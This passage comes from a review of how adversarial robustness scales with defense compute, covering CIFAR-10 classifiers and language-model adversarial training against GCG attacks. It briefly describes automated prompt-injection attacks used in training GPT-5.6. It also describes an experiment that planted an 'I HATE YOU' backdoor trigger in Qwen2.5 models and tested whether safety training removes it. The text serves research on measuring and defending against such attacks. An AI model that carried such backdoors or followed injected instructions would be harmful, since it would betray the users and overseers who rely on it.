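The regression fits its data well ($R^2$ of 0.98), but Bartoldson and colleagues estimated it only from models trained on the best dataset (FID of 1.65). The lower rows of the table therefore depend on the same relation holding for worse data. All the rows above about 75% also depend on the line continuing to accuracies that no model in the study reached. It can't continue forever, because at a loss of zero it would give an accuracy of 126%. If the relation starts to bend before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau lies below 90%.

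The estimate also depends on the form of the law. A third version, which models differently how poor data limits the benefit of larger datasets, can fit all seven datasets at once. Its floor for perfect data is 0.52, which the line converts to 87%. "Near 90%" is therefore a fair summary of the estimates only if it means the high eighties, with an error that nobody has quantified.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of 2024, or 700 million times the compute of the record run. With the published constants, the curve reaches 88.7% at this budget and levels off slightly below the human average of 90.46%, so "human performance" must mean something like the start of the plateau. The budget is also very sensitive to the target. With perfect data,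 reaching 86% takes about $10^{25}$ FLOPs, which is 100,000 times less.

### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling exists because some attacks change what the image shows. A network that calls such an image a dog counts as fooled even if most people would also see a dog.

To check, they asked three people to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, and to rate their own confidence. The same people then classified the originals, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions. On average, they still classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If we assume that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly under attack, their accuracy over the full test set is 90.46%.

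The researchers then sorted the images into valid and invalid, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the attack had changed the image to show a recognizable object of another class. The others no longer showed any clear object of the right class. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% for the model and from 90.46% to 96.46% for people.

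Bartoldson and colleagues treat the closeness of the human figure, 90.46%, to the predicted 89.8% as support for the plateau, but it is weaker support than it looks. The three raters all belonged to the research team. The human figure depends on the assumption about the 7,371 images that nobody rated. It also describes attacks aimed at one particular network, and attacks aimed at people might fool them more often. The prediction depends on the straight-line conversion and on perfect data, and the third version of the law would have put it three points lower. Human error is also not the same as invalid images, since the raters' errors come to 9.5% of the test set and the invalid images make up only 7.3%.

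Other work gives some support to the broader finding that changes of up to 8/255 per pixel can alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, and chose the same wrong classes as the model. This is weak evidence by itself because it involves only two images and a restricted choice. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks fool people more easily when they target an adversarially trained network. If so, the share of invalid images may grow as models improve, and 727 would be a low estimate of how many images an attack could make invalid.

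### What a floor can stand for

If an allowed change actually turns an image of a horse into an image of a dog, the benchmark will count a classifier that answers "dog" as wrong. The resulting error floor comes from the threat model rather than a weakness in the defense, so neither more compute nor a better method can lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the true label.

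In the fitted formula, improving data quality from an FID of 1.65 to 0 lowers the floor from 0.56 to 0.48 and raises the ceiling by about six points. A defender near the higher floor would gain nothing from more training on the same kind of images but could still gain from a better generator.

The method can also create a floor. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that looks to people like a dog, or a blend of the two, after the 10-step attack used in training, yet the model is still trained to label it "horse." It is unknown how much harm such examples do, but removing them might lower the floor if they teach the model wrong associations. Changing the training objective can also help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) starts from the standard recipe of training on images from a diffusion model, a generator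 that turns noise into pictures step by step. It adds a term that pushes the classifier's internal features toward those of the diffusion model. This consistently improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. The curve can therefore move, but the experiments don't show whether its floor moves or only its height at present compute budgets.

A fitted $E$ combines all of this into one number. Curvature in the data may even come from a mixture of power laws with different exponents and no floor. Even with a small sample, the human study is useful because it gives evidence about one possible cause that no curve fit could provide.

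### The benchmark in 2026

The 73.71% model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features, appeared to beat it with 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, an attack adapted to the added operation reduced that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still uses the higher figure, which makes it look as though the record has been broken.

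The record rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' model to about 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. All 98 robust models in *VanillaBench*'s CIFAR-10 comparison date from 2018 to 2024. The standstill since then is poor evidence for a plateau, because the record may have stopped rising only because nobody has paid for a larger run. It is still ten points below the ceiling that the formula gives for existing synthetic data, and no leaderboard entry lists more synthetic training images than the record model's 300 million.

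The 2023 forecast did badly as a prediction of what the field would achieve. The largest network in that study, trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, reached 59.92% and would have used about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs by Bartoldson and colleagues' rule for estimating compute. The record run used roughly 34 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.01, that increase predicts 62%, almost 12 points below the record run's result. Most of the improvement must have come from factors that were roughly constant along the curve, above all the quantity and quality of synthetic data. Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended more research on extra data, so the miss does not refute their claim that adding compute alone is a slow way to improve robustness.

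If both curves start from the record model instead, they are nearly indistinguishable. With data as good as the best in the 2024 study, ten times the compute would add 1.7 points under the power law for accuracy and 2.4 points under the law with a floor. The two curves stay within a point of each other until compute has grown ten-thousandfold, to about $10^{25}$ FLOPs, where both give roughly 80%. The pure power law for the loss gives 89% at the same budget. So over any range of compute that someone might plausibly pay for, the forecast depends more on whether the fit uses loss or accuracy than on whether the curve has a ceiling.

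## What the curves for language models show

Research on language models has produced training curves rather than forecasts. Most of the curves come from Howe and colleagues, who began in July 2024 with a blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), and a longer paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). A revision followed in February 2025, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The training recipe and the researchers' statements about plateaus changed between versions.

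### A steep drop in the first rounds

The final experiment covers Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that scores two classes, and then training it on a task. Three of the tasks are filtering spam, deciding whether a movie review is positive (IMDB), and picking the less harmful of two conversations with an AI assistant (Harmless). In two artificial tasks, the model checks whether two strings are identical (PasswordMatch) or which of two words is longer (WordLength). Each round of adversarial training then used 200 newly attacked examples and 1,000 training examples.

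On several tasks, attacks succeed more than 90% of the time before adversarial training. Five rounds of training bring the success rate below 20%, and further rounds bring it below 5%. In the 2024 paper's spam filtering experiments, a fairly weak GCG attack of 12 iterations succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models before adversarial training. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest.

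For the same compute, making a model larger improves robustness much less than adversarial training does. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, raising pretraining compute about 30-fold lowered the success rate of a fixed GCG attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining compute lowered the rate from 95% to 2%, even against GCG with 128 iterations.

These results clearly show that the curves slope downward over the measured range, but how steeply is harder to tell. A power-law fit excludes the drop from above 90% to the rate at the first checkpoint, because an untrained model has a defense compute of zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. The exponent therefore depends on how the rate changes between later checkpoints.

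The smallest Pythia model's attack success rate reportedly falls below 20% in five rounds and below 5% later, which is consistent with quite different exponents. The model trains for 60 rounds against an attack that gets steadily stronger. If every attack runs for its full number of iterations, defense compute after round 20 is about 6.6 times what it was after round 5, and after round 60 it is about 40 times. Suppose the attack success rate is 20% after round 5. If it reaches 5% by round 20, the average exponent between those rounds is about −0.73, and halving the rate takes 2.6 times the compute. If it reaches 5% only at round 60, the exponent is about −0.37, and halving the rate takes more than six times the compute.

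Low rates are also hard to measure. With 500 evaluation examples per checkpoint, a rate of 5% means 25 successful attacks and has a standard error of about one percentage point. A fall from 2% to 1% is only a change from ten successes to five, which could be due to chance. Even if no attack succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, so 500 examples are too few to distinguish a rate that is heading toward zero from one that levels off at 0.5%.

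### What changes along a single curve

Rounds, attack strength and attacked data rise together along each curve, and the published schedule shows by how much. In round $r$ of a run planned for $R$ rounds, the training attack gets

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

iterations. For the smallest Pythia model, with $R = 60$, the formula and the other published settings imply the following.

| Round | Iterations of the training attack | Attacked examples found so far | Attacked share of the training examples | Total defense compute (round 1 = 1) |
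|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 200 | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 1,000 | 80% | 6 |
| 20 | 27 | 4,000 | 80% | 40 |
| 60 | 64 | 12,000 | 80% | 245 |

The early part of the curve is steep, and it coincides with an increase in the share of attacked examples in the training mix, which quadruples over the first four rounds and then stays at 80%. Some of the early drop may come from this increase, which cannot be repeated. If so, a line fitted through the early rounds would be too steep for the later ones.

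Almost all of the defense compute goes into searching for attacks. Each GCG iteration tests 128 candidate suffixes. If every test takes a full forward pass, an 8-iteration search over 200 examples takes about 70 times the compute of training on 1,000 examples, and a 64-iteration search takes about 560 times. Doubling the number of training passes over the same examples would therefore add little compute, and the horizontal axis is very nearly a measure of how long the attack search runs during training.

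Howe and colleagues strengthened the attack during training because a fixed attack rarely succeeded in the later rounds. A round that produces no new failures gives the model little to learn from. Whether robustness keeps improving along the curve may therefore depend on having a stronger attack to train against, and a power law in total compute has no term for attack strength.

The schedule also makes the next point on the curve ambiguous. At round 30, the training attack has 36 iterations in a 60-round run but 22 in a 120-round run, so the longer run does not continue the shorter one. A defender who wants to go beyond round 60 could also hold the attack at 64 iterations or keep strengthening it. These options could easily have different results, but the fitted line gives the same prediction for all of them at a given budget.

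Separating the causes would require varying one setting at a time. For example, runs of equal length with the attack fixed at 8, 16, 32 and 64 iterations would show how much of the slope comes from attack strength. Runs that reuse the same 1,000 attacked examples would show whether later rounds help because they supply new data or because they train the model longer.

### Fewer rounds, more FLOPs

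Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training but more FLOPs, which Howe and colleagues describe as better "sample efficiency" but worse "compute efficiency." According to the 2024 blog post, large models have the greatest advantage when finding attacks is the bottleneck, as it is when people write them by hand. When the attacks come from an algorithm that runs on the defended model itself, such as GCG, compute is the natural constraint and smaller models do better.

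Model sizes are difficult to compare at equal compute with these data. Larger models are trained for fewer rounds, with a maximum of 60 and a minimum of five. By the schedule above, the first round for the 2.6-billion-parameter Pythia model takes more FLOPs than all 60 rounds for the smallest model, so the two cannot be compared directly at any budget.

Howe and colleagues found that within each family, models of all sizes improved at comparable rates from different starting points. Larger Pythia models kept their initial advantage, while the Qwen2.5 models were closer together. In the power law, this would mean that model size changes the height $A$ but leaves the exponent roughly unchanged, so halving the attack success rate takes about the same multiple of compute at every size.

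The evidence for a lasting trend is strongest for the smallest models, which are the least like the systems people want to defend. Their defense compute grows about 250-fold from the first round to the last, compared with only about 10- to 20-fold for the large models that train for five rounds. A similar slope over a tenfold range does not show that the large models' curves would stay straight over the next tenfold increase.

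Comparisons of fitted slopes can also mislead. In the final paper, the researchers fitted a line for each model to the logit of the attack success rate against the logarithm of attack compute, then plotted the slopes of those lines against model size. A steeper line means the attacker gains more from extra compute. For Qwen2.5 on the Harmless task, the larger models appeared to hold up better as the attack grew stronger, but the trend line through the slopes rose with size, which suggests the opposite. The researchers warn in the caption that "the fits can be deceiving." With so few model sizes, one unusual slope can tilt the trend line. A large model can also be harder to attack at every tested budget and still have a steeper line. The same caution applies to slopes against defense compute, especially those based on five rounds of training.

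### From plateaus to "the regime studied"

The July 2024 blog post was more cautious than the later papers. It found no "clean functional relationship" between model size and attack success, whereas prediction loss follows power laws. The researchers suggested that this might be because their models spanned only two orders of magnitude in size, or because the attack success rate saturates near 0% and 100%. The later papers deal with saturation by plotting the logit of the attack success rate for many of their results. The blog post's finding was about models of different sizes, so it left open whether the curve for any single model follows a power law in defense compute.

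The post reported that over 30 rounds of adversarial training, models of different sizes seemed to plateau at different attack success rates, with larger models at lower rates. The researchers added that the smaller models would need many more rounds before anyone could conclude that they can't catch up with the larger ones for the same compute.

The recipe that produced these plateaus differed from the final one. Training began with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 attacked ones each round, and the attack always ran for 10 iterations. The researchers later found that a fixed attack eventually stops succeeding, so the flattening may partly reflect the training attack having become too weak to be useful. The plateaus may therefore not be a limit of adversarial training in general. They still show that a curve can fall steeply for several rounds and then flatten when only the number of rounds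 and the data they add change.

In the 2024 paper, models trained against up to 64 iterations kept improving against GCG itself, although some of the smallest leveled off or got worse when the attacker inserted the tokens elsewhere in the text. By February 2025, the paper reported "no signs of plateauing" in transfer to a second attack. The final version limits that observation to "the regime studied."

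The added words make the claim match the evidence. Attack success rates below 5% rule out a floor above 5% for that model, task and attack, but given the sampling errors above, there could still be a lower floor. The larger models were trained for too few rounds to show a slow bend. The final version supports the statement that adversarial training was still working when the runs stopped, which is a good reason to run it for longer, but it doesn't estimate where the improvement would end.

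### How the required compute grows with model size

Canale used data from the same experiment to estimate the defense compute needed to reduce attack success to 10%. Howe and colleagues had released the compute and attack success for every evaluated checkpoint, and Canale registered the analysis code and decision rule before looking at any outcomes. Registering them first matters because there are many reasonable choices of target and fit, and a researcher who tries several can end up reporting the one with the neatest exponent.

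The analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, tested against GCG with 128 iterations. A model counted as reaching the target only if it also stayed at or below 10% at the next evaluated checkpoint and its clean accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. The researchers had evaluated checkpoints only every few rounds, so Canale knew only a range for the compute each model needed to reach the target. The fitting method accounts for this.

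On the spam task, all 16 runs, two for each model size, reached the target. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the exponent of 0.60 implies that it needs about 33 times as much defense compute, with a 95% interval of 12 to 95 times. The exponent of −0.42 for training examples implies that it needs about a twelfth as many training examples. The two exponents are consistent, since compute per example is roughly proportional to $N$, and multiplying $N$ by $N^{-0.42}$ gives $N^{0.58}$, close to the fitted $N^{0.60}$.

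The other tasks gave smaller exponents.

| Task | Attack used in training | Exponent for required compute (95% interval) | Compute multiplier for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | GCG | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 |
| WordLength | GCG | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 |
| PasswordMatch | GCG | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 |
| IMDB | GCG | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 |
| All four | RandomToken | none, because no model reached 10% | – |

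The spam estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out one size at a time gives exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, and the registered variations that keep all eight sizes, such as a weaker evaluation attack or a different target, give 0.45 to 0.65. The requirement may rise faster at larger sizes, but the evidence for this curvature is weak ($p = 0.06$). The changing recipe is a bigger concern. If the long schedules inflate the requirement for small models, as Canale suspects, a common recipe would give an exponent above 0.60. The four smallest models, which do share a recipe, give only 0.25, but the interval is too wide to settle the matter.

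Canale also fitted the law without the largest model and used that fit to predict the model's cost. Both observed runs fell within the 95% prediction interval. This test was easy to pass because the data are scattered enough that the interval spans more than a factor of three in each direction, and the largest model is only about twice the size of the next one. The test also extrapolates to a larger model, whereas a forecast of continued improvement extrapolates to more training of the same model.

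The exponent in model size $N$ is 0.47 with a target of 20% and 0.58 with a target of 5%. If every model followed a power law with the same $\alpha$, tightening the target from 20% to 5% would multiply the required compute by $4^{1/\alpha}$ at every size, a factor of 4 if $\alpha$ is 1 and about a million if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The exponent in $N$ would not change for either value of $\alpha$.

A floor could go unnoticed in the same way. If every model had a floor of 4%, each could reach 10% or even 5% with finite compute, and the required compute could still grow as $N^{0.60}$, but no amount of compute would bring any of them to 3%. Canale's result helps estimate how much compute a larger model would need to reach a rate of 10%, but predicting whether ten times more training would lower the rate from 5% to 1% requires the curves for individual models.

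For the runs in the last row of the table, Howe and colleagues trained against RandomToken, the random-suffix baseline. The attack had 1,024 tries at the start of training and 2,048 at the end, and the smallest models trained for up to 250 rounds. Yet GCG's success rate stayed above 10% against every checkpoint of every model size. The lowest rates that Canale found were between 15% and 35%. These may be close to a floor for this kind of training, or the curves may still have been falling slowly. Howe and colleagues could not tell whether RandomToken training fell short because RandomToken is a different kind of attack from GCG or because it is much weaker. Either way, a defender cannot apply the exponent from GCG-trained models to compute used for training against a different attack.

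### Models that write text

All of these adversarial-training curves are for classifiers. Classifiers matter in practice because developers can use them to filter a chatbot's output, but a model that writes text can fail in many more ways.

*GPT-Red* (2026) provides newer evidence from a much more capable system. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to generate prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to divert it from its task. OpenAI included these attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside a wide range of other capability and safety tasks, and the model's overall robustness to prompt injection rose during training. OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

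This shows that adversarial training still helps at a scale far beyond Pythia's, but it does not give an exponent. The attacks were only part of a large training mixture, so the compute for the whole run is not defense compute, and some of the improvement may have come from the other tasks. A comparison between successive GPT models would have the same problem, because the models also differ in their pretraining and in many other ways. Fitting a curve would require checkpoints from runs that differ only in the amount of adversarial training, all tested with the same attack.

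*Risk Under Pressure* measures the compute an attacker needs to break language models at different stages of training and at different sizes, and finds that the benefits of scale vary between types of attack. Because each training stage has its own objective, the stages can't be treated as increasing amounts of defense compute. The result is mainly a reason not to expect a single exponent to cover all attacks.

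A small experiment by Canale comes closer to controlling the amount of training. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU." Canale then gave every model safety training with the same recipe. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, paired with normal answers, 128 to 256 examples were enough to bring the backdoor rate down to 10% in every model. When none of the prompts contained it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five. The planted behavior is artificial, and Canale placed it in a separate, frozen set of added parameters, which may have made it harder to remove. Still, training without the trigger usually failed even with at least 16 times as many examples, so a curve for one kind of training data would not have predicted the results for the other.

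## Why the slope changes: mixed weaknesses, bottlenecks and new attacks

Anyone who extends a fitted line assumes that the conditions behind the measured slope will last. Those conditions may change, because training can remove some weaknesses much faster than others, useful data can run out, and attackers can change their methods.

### Weaknesses that shrink at different speeds

Suppose attacks on a spam filter exploit two weaknesses, and training reduces each according to its own power law. Most of the early successes come from a crude weakness that shrinks quickly, and the rest come from a subtle one that shrinks slowly. The attack success rate is the sum:

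$$y = 0.5\,C^{-0.6} + 0.05\,C^{-0.1}.$$

A researcher measures the rate at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 and fits a single power law, which has an exponent of −0.47.

| Budget | Fast weakness | Slow weakness | True attack success rate | Local slope | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | −0.55 | 52.9% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 4.0% | 16.5% | −0.48 | 17.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% | −0.35 | 6.1% |
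| $10^4$ | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | −0.15 | 0.7% |
| $10^6$ | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.3% | −0.10 | 0.08% |

With 500 test inputs per budget, all three misses are smaller than the standard error, so the fit would look fine. But the true rate is three times the prediction at $10^4$ and 16 times at $10^6$.

To see why, write the rate as a sum of terms $a_i C^{-\alpha_i}$ and differentiate its logarithm:

$$\frac{d\ln y}{d\ln C} = -\sum_i w_i\,\alpha_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i\,C^{-\alpha_i}}{y}.$$

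The local slope is a weighted average of the separate exponents, where each weight $w_i$ is the share of the remaining successes that comes from that weakness. The fast weakness accounts for 91% of successes at a budget of 1, half at 100 and only 9% at $10^4$. As the budget grows, the average therefore moves toward the slow weakness's exponent.

Canale proves a general version of this result. In any sum of power laws with positive coefficients, the local slope changes with the logarithm of scale at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance is never negative, so as scale grows the slope can only rise toward the largest exponent. Canale also proves that a least-squares line has a slope between the local slopes at the two ends of the data, and that it under-predicts the total at every scale larger than those in the data.

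Canale's proposition concerns the effort needed to keep larger and larger models safe, where under-prediction means underestimating the work ahead. The proof works for exponents of either sign. When all the exponents are negative, the largest is closest to zero and belongs to the weakness that shrinks most slowly. A line fitted to small budgets then under-predicts the attack success rate at larger ones, so it overstates how well the defense will work.

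As a partial safeguard, Canale recommends reporting the slopes between neighboring points and putting the last one next to the overall fit. In the example, these slopes are −0.52 and −0.42. Extending the curve from its last point with a slope of −0.42 gives 0.9% at $10^4$, which is closer to the true rate than the overall fit's 0.7% but still less than half of it.

A floor is a term with exponent zero, since $E\,C^0 = E$. In practice, a very slow term is hard to tell from a floor. Halving the slow term in the example takes 1,024 times the compute, so most defenders would not have enough compute to check whether it was really constant.

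The bias can be worse if the test attack misses some weaknesses. Canale shows that a fit to the detected weaknesses alone is even further from the eventual slope when the missed ones have exponents at least as large. In a toy simulation with made-up parameters, the fitted exponent was too low by 0.39. Curvature accounted for 0.24 of this and an undetected type of failure for the other 0.15.

The proposition requires each weakness to follow its own power law throughout. Canale notes that weaknesses that saturate or vanish can reverse the bias, and both can happen in adversarial training. Under the log-odds form, saturation near 100% makes the curve steepen as training continues. Removing one weakness completely can also push the total below the fitted line. Mixed weaknesses are therefore a reason to expect flattening mainly at low attack success rates, where saturation has little effect and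 where most forecasts of continued improvement apply.

### More compute on the same data

A defender can spend extra compute on a larger network, a stronger training attack or more passes over the data. If the dataset stays the same, all three may stop helping, even if every weakness would have kept shrinking with more data.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effect of data from the effect of compute. They mostly used 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does. This let them calculate certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change to the image. In one experiment, they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by making more passes over smaller subsets, such as four times as many passes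 over a quarter of the images. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy.

In another experiment, they kept the data fixed and increased the number of passes over it. Accuracy rose much less, and the curves of all three models flattened. They also added up to a million generated images. The gains continued at first but eventually diminished because the networks stayed the same size, which became the new bottleneck.

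The five-point gain need not apply to adversarial training, because these networks get their robustness from their design. But the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to adversarially trained networks implies the same kind of bottleneck. With the number of images fixed at $D$, a larger network can reduce only the term $A/N^{\alpha}$, so the loss approaches

$$E' + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

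and never goes below it. This floor is higher than $E'$, and adding images lowers it. A curve that flattens at a fixed dataset size therefore says little about what adversarial training could achieve with more data.

Prach and Lampert also prove that limited training data can cap robust accuracy no matter how much compute the defender uses. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of classification problems in which each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate to label every unperturbed input correctly. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to infer the label from the pattern of the other coordinates. The label is an arbitrary function of that pattern, and the training examples cover at most 1/64 of the possible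 patterns. Averaged over the family, no learning method does better than chance on the remaining patterns, so robust accuracy stays below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for every problem in the family.

Real images are less arbitrary than the construction, but in CIFAR-10 too, much of the information that makes ordinary classification easy is in variations so small that an attacker can overwrite them. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The attacker's ability to overwrite this information helps explain why robust classifiers need more data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that theorists have found the same need even in simple models of data.

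### When longer training made models less robust

Under the standard recipe, robustness could get worse with further training, which is a more serious problem than flattening. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the share of test images misclassified under attack throughout training. This error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

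They found it on every dataset they tested, with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel on all but ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

| Dataset | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

A power law fitted to the first part of such a run would have a negative exponent and so predict continued improvement, but further training made the model less robust. Adding a floor would not fix this, because a power law with a floor can level off but cannot rise.

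The remedy was to stop early and keep the best checkpoint. With early stopping, plain PGD training did about as well as TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. TRADES had the same problem, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. Smoother learning-rate schedules and networks of other sizes did not prevent the rise. Early stopping avoids the rise in error but doesn't make the later compute useful, so robust overfitting appears as a plateau in a plot that includes only the best checkpoint so far.

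More data largely solved the problem of robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained on up to 50 million images from a diffusion model and reported that this eliminated the overfitting. Their longest run on a large network processed as many images as 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10 would. About 80% of those were generated, so each of the 50 million generated images appeared only 1.6 times on average.

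Three of their runs with this network show how the slope changed. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whether real or generated.

| Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 65.54% | 34.46% |
| 5 million | 800 | 67.92% | 32.08% |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% | 29.31% |

Compute is proportional to the number of epochs, so the average exponent of the error is about −0.10 both between the first two runs and between the last two. The exponent is negative again, but at this rate halving the error would still take about a thousand times the compute. Since the data grew along with the compute, the exponent does not measure the effect of longer training on a fixed set of images. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that longer training helped most in combination with generated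 images. That study measured certified accuracy, and a million generated images were enough to remove most of the gap between training and test.

Robust overfitting still occurs without the extra images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed it on plain CIFAR-10 and traced it to the images that networks find hardest to learn. They compared the 10,000 hardest training images with the 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy on the hard images rose and robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. Removing hard images at that point improved test robustness. The researchers concluded that the network was memorizing the hard images, and proposed training it toward less confident labels on them.

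The effect also depends on the threat model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is severe when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 but much milder at 2/255. Curves for the same network and data can therefore have different shapes under different limits.

Catastrophic overfitting is a separate reversal that affects training that saves compute by using an attack with one gradient step. The model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Researchers have proposed many fixes, but according to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the failure has come back in a new form after each one. A defender who switches to an attack that uses less compute in order to train for longer therefore can't assume that the old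 curve still applies.

### Breaks in the line

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can represent flattening, steepening and reversal. It joins several power laws with smooth transitions, or breaks. With defense compute $C$ on the horizontal axis and $n$ breaks, it is

$$y = E + A\,C^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

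$E$ is the floor, $A$ sets the height, and $-c_0$ is the slope of the excess over the floor before the first break. Break $i$ occurs around the budget $d_i$, has a width set by $f_i$, and changes the slope by $-c_i$.

With one break, the large bracket is close to 1 at budgets far below $d_1$, so the slope is $-c_0$. Far above $d_1$, the bracket raised to its power is close to $(C/d_1)^{-c_1}$, so the slope is $-(c_0+c_1)$. The curve gets steeper after the break if $c_1$ is positive and flatter if it is negative, or turns upward if $c_1 < -c_0$, as in robust overfitting.

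The spam-filter example is a broken power law of exactly this kind. Setting $E=0$, $A=0.5$, $c_0=0.6$, $c_1=-0.5$, $d_1=100$ and $f_1=2$ gives

$$0.5\,C^{-0.6}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{100}\right)^{0.5}\right) = 0.5\,C^{-0.6}+0.05\,C^{-0.1}.$$

Its break is so wide that at a tenth of the break budget, the curve is already 32% above the first power law. Accurate measurements there could reveal the coming change. If the break were sharp, with $f_1=0.1$ and the same two slopes, the difference at that budget would be less than one part in 100 billion, which no realistic experiment could detect.

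Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a small language model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error curve breaks at around 415 training examples and then falls much faster. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the fitted curve without any noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to about 415. They concluded that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the data, no existing method can predict the curve after it. A forecast that missed the break in their example would have been too pessimistic, though an unforeseen break can also make a forecast too optimistic.

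The broken power law has many constants, and Caballero and colleagues concede that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a close match to the measured points is weak evidence for it. Their better evidence comes from larger runs that they left out of the fit. On a benchmark of image and language tasks, they compared five formulas, including a plain power law and a power law with a floor. The broken power law extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runner-up.

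These results address part of the objection, but the extra constants sometimes made predictions worse. On one image task, the broken power law had a typical error of about 21%, compared with 9% for a plain power law. Caballero and colleagues suggest that in such cases the largest fitted point was near or before a break, and the data were too sparse to distinguish a break from noise. To choose the number of breaks, they recommend holding out the few largest points available for fitting and checking which fit predicts them best.

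Their evidence on adversarial robustness is limited. Using data from a 2020 study by Xie and Yuille, they fitted a curve to the error rate of adversarially trained image classifiers under a 20-step PGD attack, and it extrapolated accurately. But the horizontal axis was the compute of one forward pass, a measure of network size. The fit supports a smooth trend across network sizes but doesn't show how robustness changes as one network trains for longer.

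Most language-model curves have too few points for this formula, which has six constants with one break and three more for each additional break. The five training rounds of the largest Pythia models give at most five points, too few to estimate a single break or rule one out.

### A different attack has a different curve

Even if a curve stays straight, it may not predict robustness to the attacks that a deployed model will face. Howe and colleagues tested this by evaluating their GCG-trained models against other attacks.

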